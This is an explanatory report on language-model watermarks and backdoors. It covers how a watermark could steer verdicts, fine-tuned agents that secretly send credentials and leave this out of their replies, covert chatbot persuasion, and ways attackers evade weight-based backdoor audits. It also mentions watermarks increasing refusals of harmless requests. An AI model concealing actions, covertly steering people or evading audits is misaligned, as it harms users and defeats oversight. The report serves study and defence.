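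*Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) separates three guarantees that a watermark won't distort a model's output, which cover one token, one whole answer and many answers. The third requires that no watermark key is ever repeated, but existing ways of generating keys make repeats inevitable. In *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026), Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues point out that a distortion-free scheme can heavily distort the probabilities for one set of pseudorandom numbers, provided that the distortions cancel out over all sets. A person waiting for a decision gets an answer generated with only one set, so the distortions don't cancel out for them.

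### From marking to steering

The operation that marks text could also push a decision. The figures below are calculations from the formulas, not experimental results. Suppose a model is about to write its verdict on a licence application, and someone has added a bonus of δ to "approve" alone. Then

new odds = old odds × e^δ

If "approve" and "reject" were equally likely, a bonus of 2 raises "approve" to 88 per cent.

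| Probability of "approve" before | After a bonus of 2 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 90% | 99% |

The bonus would change the outcome of many close cases and have much less effect on clear ones, rather like the ten extra points for the paving firm's bid.

An ordinary watermark wouldn't reliably steer a model towards one verdict, because its lists change with the preceding words. With γ at 0.5, "approve" is green and "reject" red in about a quarter of contexts, and the colours are reversed in another quarter. In the remaining half, both words have the same colour, so the bonus doesn't favour either. If the verdicts started out equally likely, the chance of "approve" is 88, 12 or 50 per cent depending on the context, which averages 50. To steer varied text in one direction, someone would need to choose the green words by meaning, so that "approve" and similar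 words are always on the list.

The pushes don't cancel completely when one verdict starts out less likely. By the same calculation, a verdict with a 20 per cent chance rises to 27 per cent on average. A green-list watermark therefore makes unlikely answers somewhat more common, without anyone choosing which ones.

Fixed templates are a more serious exception. Suppose every report ends with "Recommendation:" and then the verdict. If the lists depend only on the preceding token, here a colon, every applicant gets the same list. A random key would have about a one-in-four chance of favouring "approve" every time. A dishonest operator could try several keys and keep one that favours "approve", without choosing the words on any list by their meaning.

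A distortion-free scheme with a fixed key has the same weakness. If "approve" gets 0.9 and "reject" gets 0.5 in every report, the model approves every application to which it gives more than about a 13 per cent chance of approval. Switching off the watermark for repeated passages doesn't help if the software checks for repeats only within each answer, as in the method Sander and colleagues describe. TextSeal itself chooses randomly between two keys, which would reduce the effect but not necessarily remove it.

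Some watermarks are designed to push a model's word choices more consistently. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) builds a watermark into the last layer of open-weight models, where users can't simply switch it off. The watermark selects from a limited number of green lists so that passages with similar meanings get similar bonuses, which helps it survive paraphrasing. Rewording an application might therefore leave the push unchanged. The lists are still pseudorandom, so this doesn't steer the model towards a particular verdict. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a scheme that comes closer to choosing words for their meaning, adding slight biases towards green tokens relevant to the topic so that the marked text sounds more natural.

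*Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to doubt that text watermarks steer decisions: an agent needs many tokens to express one choice, such as which tool to call, so a bonus on each token mostly affects the wording. This argument is persuasive for long commands but less so for a one-word verdict.

Researchers have designed watermarks that act directly on an agent's choices, and these are the closest published parallel to steering. *Agent Guide* (2025) raises the probability of selected actions. In its example, the watermark shifts the chances of an agent that would otherwise bookmark a post 40 per cent of the time and tag or like it 30 per cent of the time each. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentMark*, warn that such small shifts can build up over a long task and cause the agent to drift off course or fail. Their own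 method asks the agent to list the probability of each action and follows those probabilities at every step. An and colleagues shift the probabilities by adding a bonus of up to 2 to actions selected by the watermark's key and the agent's recent behaviour, and report that their agents remained as useful as before. None of the three methods is designed to produce a particular outcome.

A list chosen for meaning might also escape tests for watermarks. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) makes a model choose from a small set of options after different pieces of text. An unmarked model may favour one option, but that preference doesn't depend strongly on the preceding text, whereas a green-list watermark makes it vary with that text. A constant bias towards "approve" would probably look like an ordinary preference.

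Checks on fluency might not help either. *Watermarkability* (2026) reports that the same bonus tends to do more damage when the model had given the favoured words little probability. "Approve" is already a natural word in a verdict, so favouring it would reduce fluency only slightly.

### Measured side effects

Dang and colleagues had Llama 2 continue a news report about a week's trading, with and without watermarks. In the unmarked version, the Nasdaq share index had dropped 0.7 per cent and the US economy had grown at an annual rate of 2.5 per cent. With the green-list watermark, the Nasdaq figure stayed the same but the growth figure became 3.5 per cent. With other watermarks, the reported Nasdaq fall was 0.6, 1.2 or 1.4 per cent, and the reported growth rate was as low as 1 per cent. The researchers warn that such changes could be dangerous in financial reports or legal documents.

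The warning is reasonable, but the example is weak evidence that watermarks caused the errors. Neither figure was in the prompt, so the model had to recall or invent them, and it might have given different ones on a second try even without a watermark. One of the schemes that changed the figures is distortion-free. A better test would compare many watermarked and unwatermarked answers with the true figures.

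Four of the watermarking schemes that Dang and colleagues tested lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam questions by at most 2.3 percentage points. Two others lowered it far more, one of them from 58.9 to 20.9 per cent on the Mistral model. The researchers attribute these larger drops mainly to the use of supporting models that had not been adapted to the task.

*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) provides broader evidence from tests of a green-list watermark and a distortion-free one on four small assistants. Another model judged the assistants' answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Both watermarks lowered truthfulness in all four assistants, and the green-list one lowered it more.

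The effects on safety differed between models. In Phi-3-Mini, refusals of harmless requests rose by 14.2 per cent with the green-list watermark and 43.5 per cent with the distortion-free one. The model also gave fewer unsafe answers, but mainly because it had become more cautious in general. In Qwen2-7B, refusals of harmless requests fell by 7.0 and 9.1 per cent, while unsafe answers rose by 1.2 and 3.9 per cent.

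Verma and colleagues suggest that the distortion-free watermark reduced truthfulness because restricting the randomness changes the path an answer takes, even when the average probabilities stay the same. But if a scheme fully preserved the probabilities of whole answers, truthfulness averaged over all keys could not change. The loss probably came from the particular key, from repeated passages, or from both, so another key might have given a different result. The green-list result is easier to explain, because that scheme makes unlikely tokens more common.

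Verma and colleagues largely reversed the damage by having the model write two to four watermarked answers and letting a reward model choose the best. The answers have to differ, so they had to add some randomness to the distortion-free scheme, which gave up its formal guarantee.

Sander and colleagues found much smaller effects with TextSeal. On 12 benchmarks, Qwen3.5-27B, a newer and larger model, averaged 70.6 per cent both with and without the watermark at one randomness setting, and 69.1 and 69.3 per cent respectively at a higher one. With the watermark, its score on one coding test fell from 97.0 to 93.3 per cent at the lower setting, largely because the watermarked answers left out a line that imports a standard component. Watermarked and unwatermarked results differed by about as much as repeated runs with different keys and random seeds.

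People also compared 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages. The marked answer won 643 comparisons, the unmarked one won 620, and the rest were ties. This is good evidence that ordinary readers won't notice the watermark. It is weak evidence about harmful requests or close decisions, though, because the questions were ordinary and most benchmark questions have a single right answer.

### Backdoors as proof of ownership

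Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the software that marks its text, so a lasting watermark has to be in the weights. In 2018, Adi and colleagues proposed using a backdoor as this kind of watermark in image classifiers. The owner trains the network to give unusual answers to a secret set of inputs, then uses those inputs to identify copies.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mark Your LLM*, adapted the idea to language models by adding poisoned examples to the training data, with a target word as the payload. To test a suspected copy, the owner sends it N prompts containing the trigger and counts the replies, t, that contain the target. If an unrelated model would produce the target with probability p₀, the chance of getting at least t is

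P(X ≥ t) = Σ C(N, k) p₀ᵏ (1 − p₀)^(N−k), summed from k = t to N

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies out of N. Suppose p₀ is 1 per cent and 10 of 100 replies contain the target. An unrelated model would do this well only about 8 times in 100 million, so the owner has strong evidence of copying.

Xu and colleagues could still detect the watermark in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B after every kind of further training they tried, including additional pretraining and reinforcement learning. They also trained models to produce text watermarks without special software, but these were less durable, and additional pretraining of all the weights erased them completely.

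An owner plants a watermark the same way an attacker plants a backdoor, but the planted response is harmless. The owner also reveals the trigger when it is time to prove a claim, while an attacker hopes nobody finds it. Until the owner reveals the trigger, a customer can't tell from tests whether a model has a harmless watermark, a harmful backdoor or both. The owner could reduce this uncertainty by announcing that a watermark exists and what it does, without disclosing the trigger, but customers would still have to trust the owner that nothing else is there.

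OpenStamp marks the text itself, without needing a trigger. Its detector caught at least 99 per cent of marked text while flagging 1 per cent of unmarked text. The developer has to keep the model's original last layer private, because anyone with both the original and the watermarked layer could recover the watermark by subtraction. The method therefore doesn't work for models whose original weights are already public.

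### How a watermark passes to another model

A text watermark can spread to a new model trained on marked text. In marked text, certain tokens follow certain phrases more often than they otherwise would, and the new model learns this pattern. Researchers call such a watermark "radioactive". It can help a company discover that a competitor has trained a model on the company's output without permission.

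Sander and colleagues had a teacher model with 14 billion weights solve mathematics problems with and without watermarks, then fine-tuned a student model with 3 billion weights on the solutions. To detect the watermark, they gave the student passages from its training data and checked which token it predicted as most likely to come next. With TextSeal, the student's bias towards the tokens marked by the key would occur by chance with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. The two models differed in size, so the watermark's transfer doesn't depend on identical starting weights, whereas subliminal learning appears to.

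The watermarks did not significantly change how well the students performed. Before fine-tuning, the student solved 64.5 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems.

| Watermark in the training text | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 75.5% |
| SynthID | 75.2% |
| Basic distortion-free scheme | 78.8% |
| TextSeal | 79.9% |

The higher scores don't mean that watermarks improve training, because the number of solutions varied and the differences changed when the researchers equalized it. They also kept only solutions with the right answer, which would have removed mistakes caused by a watermark. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a watermark could affect a student's opinions or recommendations. If someone chose the list for its meaning, the student would presumably learn the slant too, as Alpaca did from slanted answers about Joe Biden.

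### False attribution

A high z score means that a text has more favoured tokens than chance would explain, but it doesn't identify who put them there. Dang and colleagues describe spoofing attacks, in which someone imitates a company's watermark so that a detector attributes their text to the company's model. A forger could use this to make a company appear responsible for abusive or dangerous text, and a newspaper might then blame the wrong company. A spoofed watermark might also lead a school to conclude wrongly that a pupil had used a chatbot.

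Forgery usually requires many marked samples and works only against some schemes. A green list that never changes is the easiest to work out, and lists get harder to work out as they depend on more of the preceding tokens. But in a basic green-list scheme, depending on more tokens also makes the watermark easier to damage by editing, since changing one token disrupts the lists for several that follow. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest using several keys and picking one at random for each answer, which makes the pattern harder to learn.

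Text can also be attributed to the wrong source when nobody has forged a watermark. At a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000, a service that checks a million human-written essays would wrongly flag about 30. A model can also learn a watermark from its training data. Xu and colleagues could detect the watermark in individual texts written by such models, at least before further training weakened it. If one company trains its model on another's marked output, a detector may therefore attribute the new model's text to the other company.

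## How altered output changes decisions

A planted answer does harm only if a person or a program acts on it. The number of decisions it changes depends on how often people consult the model, how often the trigger appears, how often the trigger then produces the payload, and how often users follow the planted answer.

### Counting changed outcomes

A rough estimate multiplies four numbers:

changed outcomes = N × t × a × f

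N is the number of decisions people make with the model, and t is the share that contain the trigger. The model alters its recommendation in a share a of those cases, and f is the share of altered recommendations that change what the user decides. Suppose an organisation makes 10,000 decisions a year with a tampered model. If 2 per cent contain the trigger, the payload appears in 90 per cent of those, and users follow 60 per cent of the altered recommendations, the result is

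10,000 × 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 108

It is easy to overstate f by counting users who agree with the model but would have made the attacker's choice anyway, since their decisions haven't changed. The formula also relies on users' average behaviour, which is a poor guide if they check most carefully in the cases that contain the trigger.

An organisation can count N itself. Attack success rates give a, and in the experiments already described they ranged from 40 per cent for slanted answers about Joe Biden to nearly 100 per cent for some agents. The attacker largely chooses t, which can't be measured in public use because no backdoor has been confirmed there. Psychologists and political scientists have measured f, or something close to it, in several experiments.

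*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates whether voters receive a persuasive message from whether they accept it. In the formula, t and a determine what people receive, and f measures acceptance.

### Advice on a single choice

Hiring tests f directly because people see a recommendation just before they decide. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen applicants for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner, in 1,526 scenarios. Participants saw two white men and two men from one other racial group, all equally qualified, plus a fifth applicant who lacked the qualifications, and picked three to interview. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations, which let them set the exact degree of bias.

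Participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no recommendations or balanced ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. The University of Washington, where most of the team works, reports that people mirrored moderate bias, and that when the bias was severe, their choices were only slightly less biased than the recommendations.

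The 90 per cent figure overstates f, because roughly half the choices would have favoured that group anyway. The recommendations changed about 40 in every 100. Participants also gave up nothing by following them. Anyone who rejected the unqualified applicant had to drop just one of four equally good ones, so the recommendation served as a tie-break. A manager might resist more if the model ranked a weak applicant above a strong one. But an attacker can gain a lot from close cases alone, as the paving firm did with its ten extra points.

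People followed a biased AI less often in a quick perceptual task in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed their answer in 32.72 per cent of trials where the AI disagreed with them, and in 0.3 per cent where it agreed.

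Relevant training may lower the figure further. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, gave US medical licensing questions to 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. After answering, participants read an analysis by an unaltered model and could revise their answers. The analyses raised overall accuracy from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent. When participants were right and the model was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer 10.3 per cent of the time.

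That may be too low for a tampered model, because these models were wrong by accident and hadn't been altered to persuade people of a chosen answer. The participants, as a group, also got fewer than half their initial answers right, so they are an imperfect stand-in for practising doctors. Those who explained why they changed their minds most often said, in effect, that they had deferred to the AI as an expert.

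### Advisers that are consistently wrong

People might learn to ignore a bad adviser, which would reduce f over time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong.

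When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently accurate adviser persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the wrong adviser persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the accurate one 38 per cent. People learned to distrust bad advice, but only when they were told the correct answers. Many real decisions provide no such feedback, as when an official awards a contract and never finds out how the losing bidder would have performed.

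A backdoored model, however, gives good advice until the trigger appears. The first experiment, which included feedback, came closer to this for 24 participants. Their adviser was right in four conversations, then argued for a false answer in the fifth and persuaded 96 per cent of them. The group was small, and its members had little confidence on the fifth question to begin with. The researchers estimated that around 40 per cent of participants would have switched on such questions by chance. Even so, the result suggests that a good record makes a later falsehood more persuasive.

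Participants were also poor at working out why an adviser was wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the always-wrong adviser 5.7 for making honest mistakes and 5.9 for following instructions to mislead them. Someone who notices a false answer from a tampered model may similarly mistake it for an ordinary error.

### Opinions formed while writing or chatting

An altered model can also change what people think without recommending anything. Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied this with biased autocomplete and published the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total.

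In the first study, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing. Some saw suggested phrases of about 24 words that favoured testing, and could accept them with a keystroke. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the suggestions than those of people who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted no suggestions. A plain list of the same arguments had a weaker effect, so writing alongside the suggestions seems to add to the effect.

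In the second experiment, researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the suggestions. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift. The experiments measured only short-term effects, and people writing essays for a study have little reason to defend their original views.

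Partisan chatbots produced a similar result. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. They used hidden instructions to bias GPT-3.5. In one task, participants asked the chatbot about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. In five of eight comparisons, the biased chatbots significantly changed opinions relative to the neutral one. Two of the three exceptions involved the liberal chatbot on topics that liberals usually support, where the neutral chatbot also moved people in the same direction.

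In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. The chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques whatever their bias but emphasised different considerations, such as safety or fairness, so a reader checking each sentence for errors might find none.

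Fisher and colleagues found that about 54 per cent of people who used a biased chatbot recognised the bias, but found no sign that recognising it protected them. The researchers acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. People who said they knew more about AI than average were slightly less affected on some measures, but the researchers didn't assign that knowledge at random, so it may not be the cause.

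Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment on bias that, unlike the bias described above, nobody had asked for. Its 1,912 participants read about two historical events, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968, either in Wikipedia or in default summaries by GPT-4o. The summaries led to slightly more liberal opinions about the events than Wikipedia did, and the researchers attribute this to leanings the model had absorbed in training. The bias was therefore in the model's weights, where a deliberately planted bias would also be.

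### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most of these studies required participants to discuss the topic, which they might never raise in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore built a working chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters from three US states use it as an everyday assistant (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*).

After participants had used a chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group's chatbot argued against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups kept the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

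| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The margin of error on the 1-point change runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert campaign may have had no effect on that measure.

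Limited reach explains part of the difference. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people assigned to it never saw a mention. That was after the researchers added suggested topics and an economics story to the site because so few people were raising the subject.

Limited reach explains only part of the covert chatbot's smaller effect. Assignment to it raised the share of people who received at least one of its arguments by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives a shift of about 0.07 standard deviations among the people it reached, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Poor reach therefore cut the campaign's effect by about half, and weak arguments reduced it by a further factor of about five. The covert conversations contained a median of 54 words on basic income,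 compared with 212 in the open ones.

People whose earlier chats offered the most openings for covert arguments later received more than twice as many of them as people whose chats offered the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The formula's simple multiplication may therefore exaggerate the effect of repeatedly exposing the same person.

Users of the covert chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade its users both effectively and secretly just by changing a chatbot's instructions. This is convincing for political opinions, but it applies less well to an outsider who tampers with somebody else's model, since the outsider doesn't lose the customers. The researchers also expect independent audits to detect politicised answers, but to detect a backdoor,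 an auditor would have to include the trigger in the test questions.

### Why the results differ

The autocomplete suggestions were also covert, yet they moved opinions about as far as the open conversation did, so secrecy can't explain why the eight-week campaign was weak. The difference is that every essay writer had to spend several minutes on the subject, while users in the campaign did not. Velez and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller test on their own platform, where they gave the chatbot a similar covert instruction to favour social media and paid people to discuss social media with it. Opinions shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and the shift was still 0.101 three weeks later.

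The effect on opinions may also fade with time. Among participants whose chats offered an opening to discuss basic income within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, almost three times the overall figure. This is only a hint of fading, because those participants may have differed in other ways.

An attacker faces neither problem when someone asks a model for help with a particular choice, because the user brings up the subject and decides right away. A user who wants a recommendation may also be more open to one. In Fisher and colleagues' study, 48 per cent of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion during the budget task, compared with about 6 per cent when learning about a political topic.

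A backdoor triggered by a request for advice could therefore affect each person it reaches much more than a general slant would, but it might reach very few people. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic data from September 2026 in which requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01 per cent of US conversations with Claude, or one in 10,000 (t = 0.0001 in the formula). But when a company uses a model only to screen job applicants, nearly every use is a request for a recommendation.

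In the worked example, the tampered model altered 180 recommendations before anyone decided whether to follow them. Applying the measured values of f shows how much the outcome depends on the task.

| Task | Share of altered recommendations that change the decision | Changed outcomes out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, where the person was right at first (Cheng and colleagues) | 10.3% | 19 |
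| Judging faces (*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*) | 32.7% | 59 |
| Choosing among equal applicants (Wilson and colleagues) | About 40% | 72 |
| Reasoning questions, no feedback (Jones and colleagues) | 48% | 86 |
| A program carries out the output unchecked | 100% | 180 |

These figures come from different tasks and populations, so they are only roughly comparable. They suggest that the 60 per cent in the worked example is somewhat high for advice to people, except when the user has little idea of the answer and the model has been right before.

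### Prompted bias and planted bias

None of these experiments used a backdoored model. Researchers put the bias in a hidden prompt, simulated the recommendations or studied faults that the models already had. The results should still help estimate f, because a user sees only the output, and the same words should have the same effect whether a prompt or a change to the weights produced them.

It is unclear whether a planted backdoor would produce the same words as a prompt. A prompted model can keep arguing for its assigned answer through several rounds of objections. Most backdoor experiments test a single reply, and a payload that depends on one trigger phrase might fade as the conversation continues. But training can be more effective than prompting, as Yan and colleagues found with slanted answers about Biden. Velez and colleagues also note that post-training can make models more persuasive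 than instructions alone do, but they did not test this.

A backdoored model would also be accurate most of the time, whereas the partisan chatbots and the autocomplete were biased throughout. Users would therefore have fewer chances to notice a pattern in the backdoored model's output and more reason to trust it. The experiments may underestimate f for a well-hidden backdoor for this reason, but they may overestimate it for important decisions, since participants had little to lose by following bad advice.

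Researchers could test this by giving one group a model with a known, harmless backdoor and another group the untampered original, then comparing the groups' decisions on the same cases that contain the trigger. That would measure a and f together.

### When a program acts on the output

If software carries out a model's output automatically, nobody has to be persuaded, and f is close to 1 unless another program blocks the action. The poisoned command-line agents that Hu and colleagues trained are an example. The user may still read the agent's account of its work, but only after the action has taken place.

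In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) showed that this account can be useless as evidence. They fine-tuned two open-weight Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, as software agents. When triggered by a system date in 2026, the agent did the job the user requested but also issued a tool call that sent the user's credentials to an outside store.

The agents issued the hidden call in at least 99.6 per cent of 1,000 triggered requests, and in at most 0.6 per cent of requests without the trigger. In 95 to 97 per cent of cases, they made it alongside the call the user wanted. In the main tests, no reply mentioned the hidden call. An untampered model that saw the same call and its result in the conversation mentioned the upload in over 90 per cent of its replies, so the omission came from the fine-tuning. The poisoned examples contained the hidden call but kept the original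 replies, which taught the agents not to mention it.

Pallakonda and colleagues trained the smaller model 161 times to find out how many poisoned examples the backdoor required. It never appeared with fewer than 750, however little clean data there was, and became common at about 1,000. Some simpler fine-tuning backdoors have been planted with only a few dozen. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also issued the hidden call on more than 2 per cent of ordinary requests, which would make them easier to detect.

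After the trigger date, every request contains the trigger. The formula predicts at least 9,960 thefts from 10,000 requests, but the attacker needs only the first. Counting changed outcomes is useful when each decision does separate harm, as with contract awards, but is of little use when a single action does all the harm. Pallakonda and colleagues tested only theft, but an agent with suitable access could instead change a record or place an order, without any data leaving the organisation.

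People can also gradually stop checking a model's advice. Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to review each tool call at first, then switch to automatic approval as the agent keeps getting things right. Because the model behaves well before the trigger, the one person who might have stopped the payload would no longer be checking.

### Checks that catch the hidden call

The attack leaves the user's conversation looking normal, but the agent still has to issue the call. Pallakonda and colleagues tried four ways to detect the attack or its traces in the model.

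| Check | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect each tool call before it runs | The agent's calls and conversation | Caught every hidden call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| Sample unusually random answers | The weights and a way to recognise the payload | The hidden call appeared on about 2–4% of ordinary prompts, and never in clean models |
| Compare the weights with the original's | The original model and the fine-tuning recipe | The largest change was 1.5 to 2.2 times that in a clean fine-tuned model |
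| Run safety and factual benchmarks | Test questions and a clean fine-tuned model | No reliable difference |

The first check has two stages. A small classifier takes about 4 milliseconds to rate each call as safe, suspicious or critical. On its own, it caught every hidden call but wrongly flagged 16.35 per cent of legitimate ones. Critical calls therefore go to a language model that reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justified them. This reduced false alarms to 1.73 per cent and took about half a second per call on average. At that false-alarm rate, an agent that makes 500 legitimate calls a day would still cause about nine false alarms. A smaller language model in the second stage caused fewer false alarms but let two of the hidden calls through.

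The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence than it appears, because every malicious call in the test was the same command in a different conversation. It is encouraging that the classifier hadn't seen that command in training, but uploading credentials to an unknown address looks suspicious almost anywhere. A payload that changed one figure in a payment file would look much more like normal work, and the second model might reasonably classify it as something the user had requested.

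The sampling check works because high randomness weakens the link between trigger and payload, so the payload sometimes appears without its trigger. The researchers searched for the exact command they had planted, but a real defender wouldn't know that command and would need something like the classifier to spot it. The weight comparison requires a clean model trained the same way, which a site that hosts models might be able to get but an ordinary user could not.

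### Filters and merged code

Inspecting tool calls doesn't help when the harmful output is an ordinary verdict. Suppose a platform uses a model to screen images and sends people only the ones it flags. If a backdoor makes the model rate a harmful image as safe, as in the screening models that Dabholkar and colleagues altered, the image goes online without anybody looking at it. Human review can only catch harmless images that the model flags by mistake.

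The attacker also submits the images, so it doesn't matter what share of all traffic contains the trigger. If somebody sends 200 marked images and the payload works 98 per cent of the time, 196 get through, whether the platform handles ten thousand images a day or ten million. A filter that rejects job applicants does harm through what it blocks instead. The recruiter never sees the rejected applications, and the applicants don't know why they failed.

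With code, f is the share of altered changes that a team merges into the main program. Automated tests mostly check whether the program does its job, so code that works but contains a security hole can pass them. Suppose a coding agent proposes 400 changes a month, 5 per cent involve the trigger, and 90 per cent of those contain a flaw. If the team merges 70 per cent of the flawed changes, it adds about 13 flaws a month. Each flaw reaches everybody who runs the program, so a single merge can do more damage than a single wrong recommendation.

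A reviewer can reduce that 70 per cent, provided the reviewer's judgement is independent. Some teams have a language model review code before merging it. If the same tampered model writes and reviews the code, the text that triggered the flaw may still be present during the review, and the model could approve the flaw it inserted.

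## Finding and removing a backdoor

Checking a model's output can block a payload, but the backdoor stays in the weights. Defenders would rather find it before anyone relies on the model, and their options depend on what they can access. A developer may have the training data. Someone who buys a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model can often download the original for comparison. Other users have only the weights of the suspect model, and customers of an online service see only the model's answers.

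### Searching the training data

Anyone who has the training data can search it for poison. Lamerton and Roger had a commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 random conversations from each of their training sets and rate how worrying each was. The ratings helped identify poisoned conversations even when these made up only about 3 per cent of the set, but harmless conversations received more of the top ratings as the poison became rarer.

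This poison was fairly easy to recognise because the assistant in the poisoned conversations encourages users towards extreme acts. A monitor would find less evidence in mildly slanted answers about a politician, and almost none in the number sequences that carry a trait in subliminal learning. A small sample can also miss the poison. At a poison rate of 0.1 per cent, a sample of 100 conversations would include a poisoned one only about one time in ten. A developer can screen a whole fine-tuning set, but screening trillions of tokens of web text would cost far more.

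### Comparing the suspect with a clean version

Let W be the suspect model's weights and W₀ the weights of the trusted model it was fine-tuned from. The difference, ΔW = W − W₀, contains everything that fine-tuning changed, so the auditor has to separate a possible backdoor from ordinary learning.

Khilar does this by measuring how strongly ΔW acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever the data. Two unrelated clean versions of one model ranked the tokens in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tuned several clean versions for comparison and calculated

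z = (token's score in the suspect − its average in clean versions) / its standard deviation in clean versions

In a test model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" had the highest z of 49,152 tokens. The method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. It never runs the suspect model, so the payload cannot do harm during the audit.

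An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar trained eight models with a penalty on the method's score, and the method failed on all of them although their backdoors still worked every time. In each model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method reads, so a better way of combining the readings might recover it. In another test, Khilar restored every weight the method reads to its original value, and the attack still succeeded 97 per cent of the time. This showed that the method detects a trace of the backdoor rather than its mechanism.

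Poisoned adapters may also be harder to detect in larger models. Khilar cites earlier work on detecting them from their weights alone. The method was scored by the chance that it rates a random poisoned adapter as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights but only 0.65 for models with 7 billion.

Auditors can also compare the two models' internal activity, or the probabilities they give to the next token. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested all three comparisons on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They turned each difference into a ranked list of words, hoping that a hidden behaviour involving whales, for example, would put "whale" near the top. The best method, which compared weights, put a word naming the hidden behaviour in the top ten in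 11 of 12 settings. The researchers stress that this is not a detection rate, because they knew which word to look for. An auditor would have to notice it among unrelated words.

Each kind of comparison had a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

| What the auditor compares | Attacker trains the model to match the original on clean text | Attacker reorders neurons, or trains only some of the layers' components |
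|---|---|---|
| Weights | Still works | Fails |
| Internal activity | Fails | Still works |
| Output probabilities | Fails | Still works |

An attacker can reorder a layer's neurons without changing the model's answers, so that subtracting the original weights compares each neuron with the wrong one. An auditor could run more than one kind of comparison, though the attacker could try to combine evasions.

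Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained harmless control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, designed to find the trigger, ranked it just as high in the controls. Finding an odd phrase in the weights therefore shows only that the model learned to recognise it, so the auditor still has to test whether the phrase changes the model's answers.

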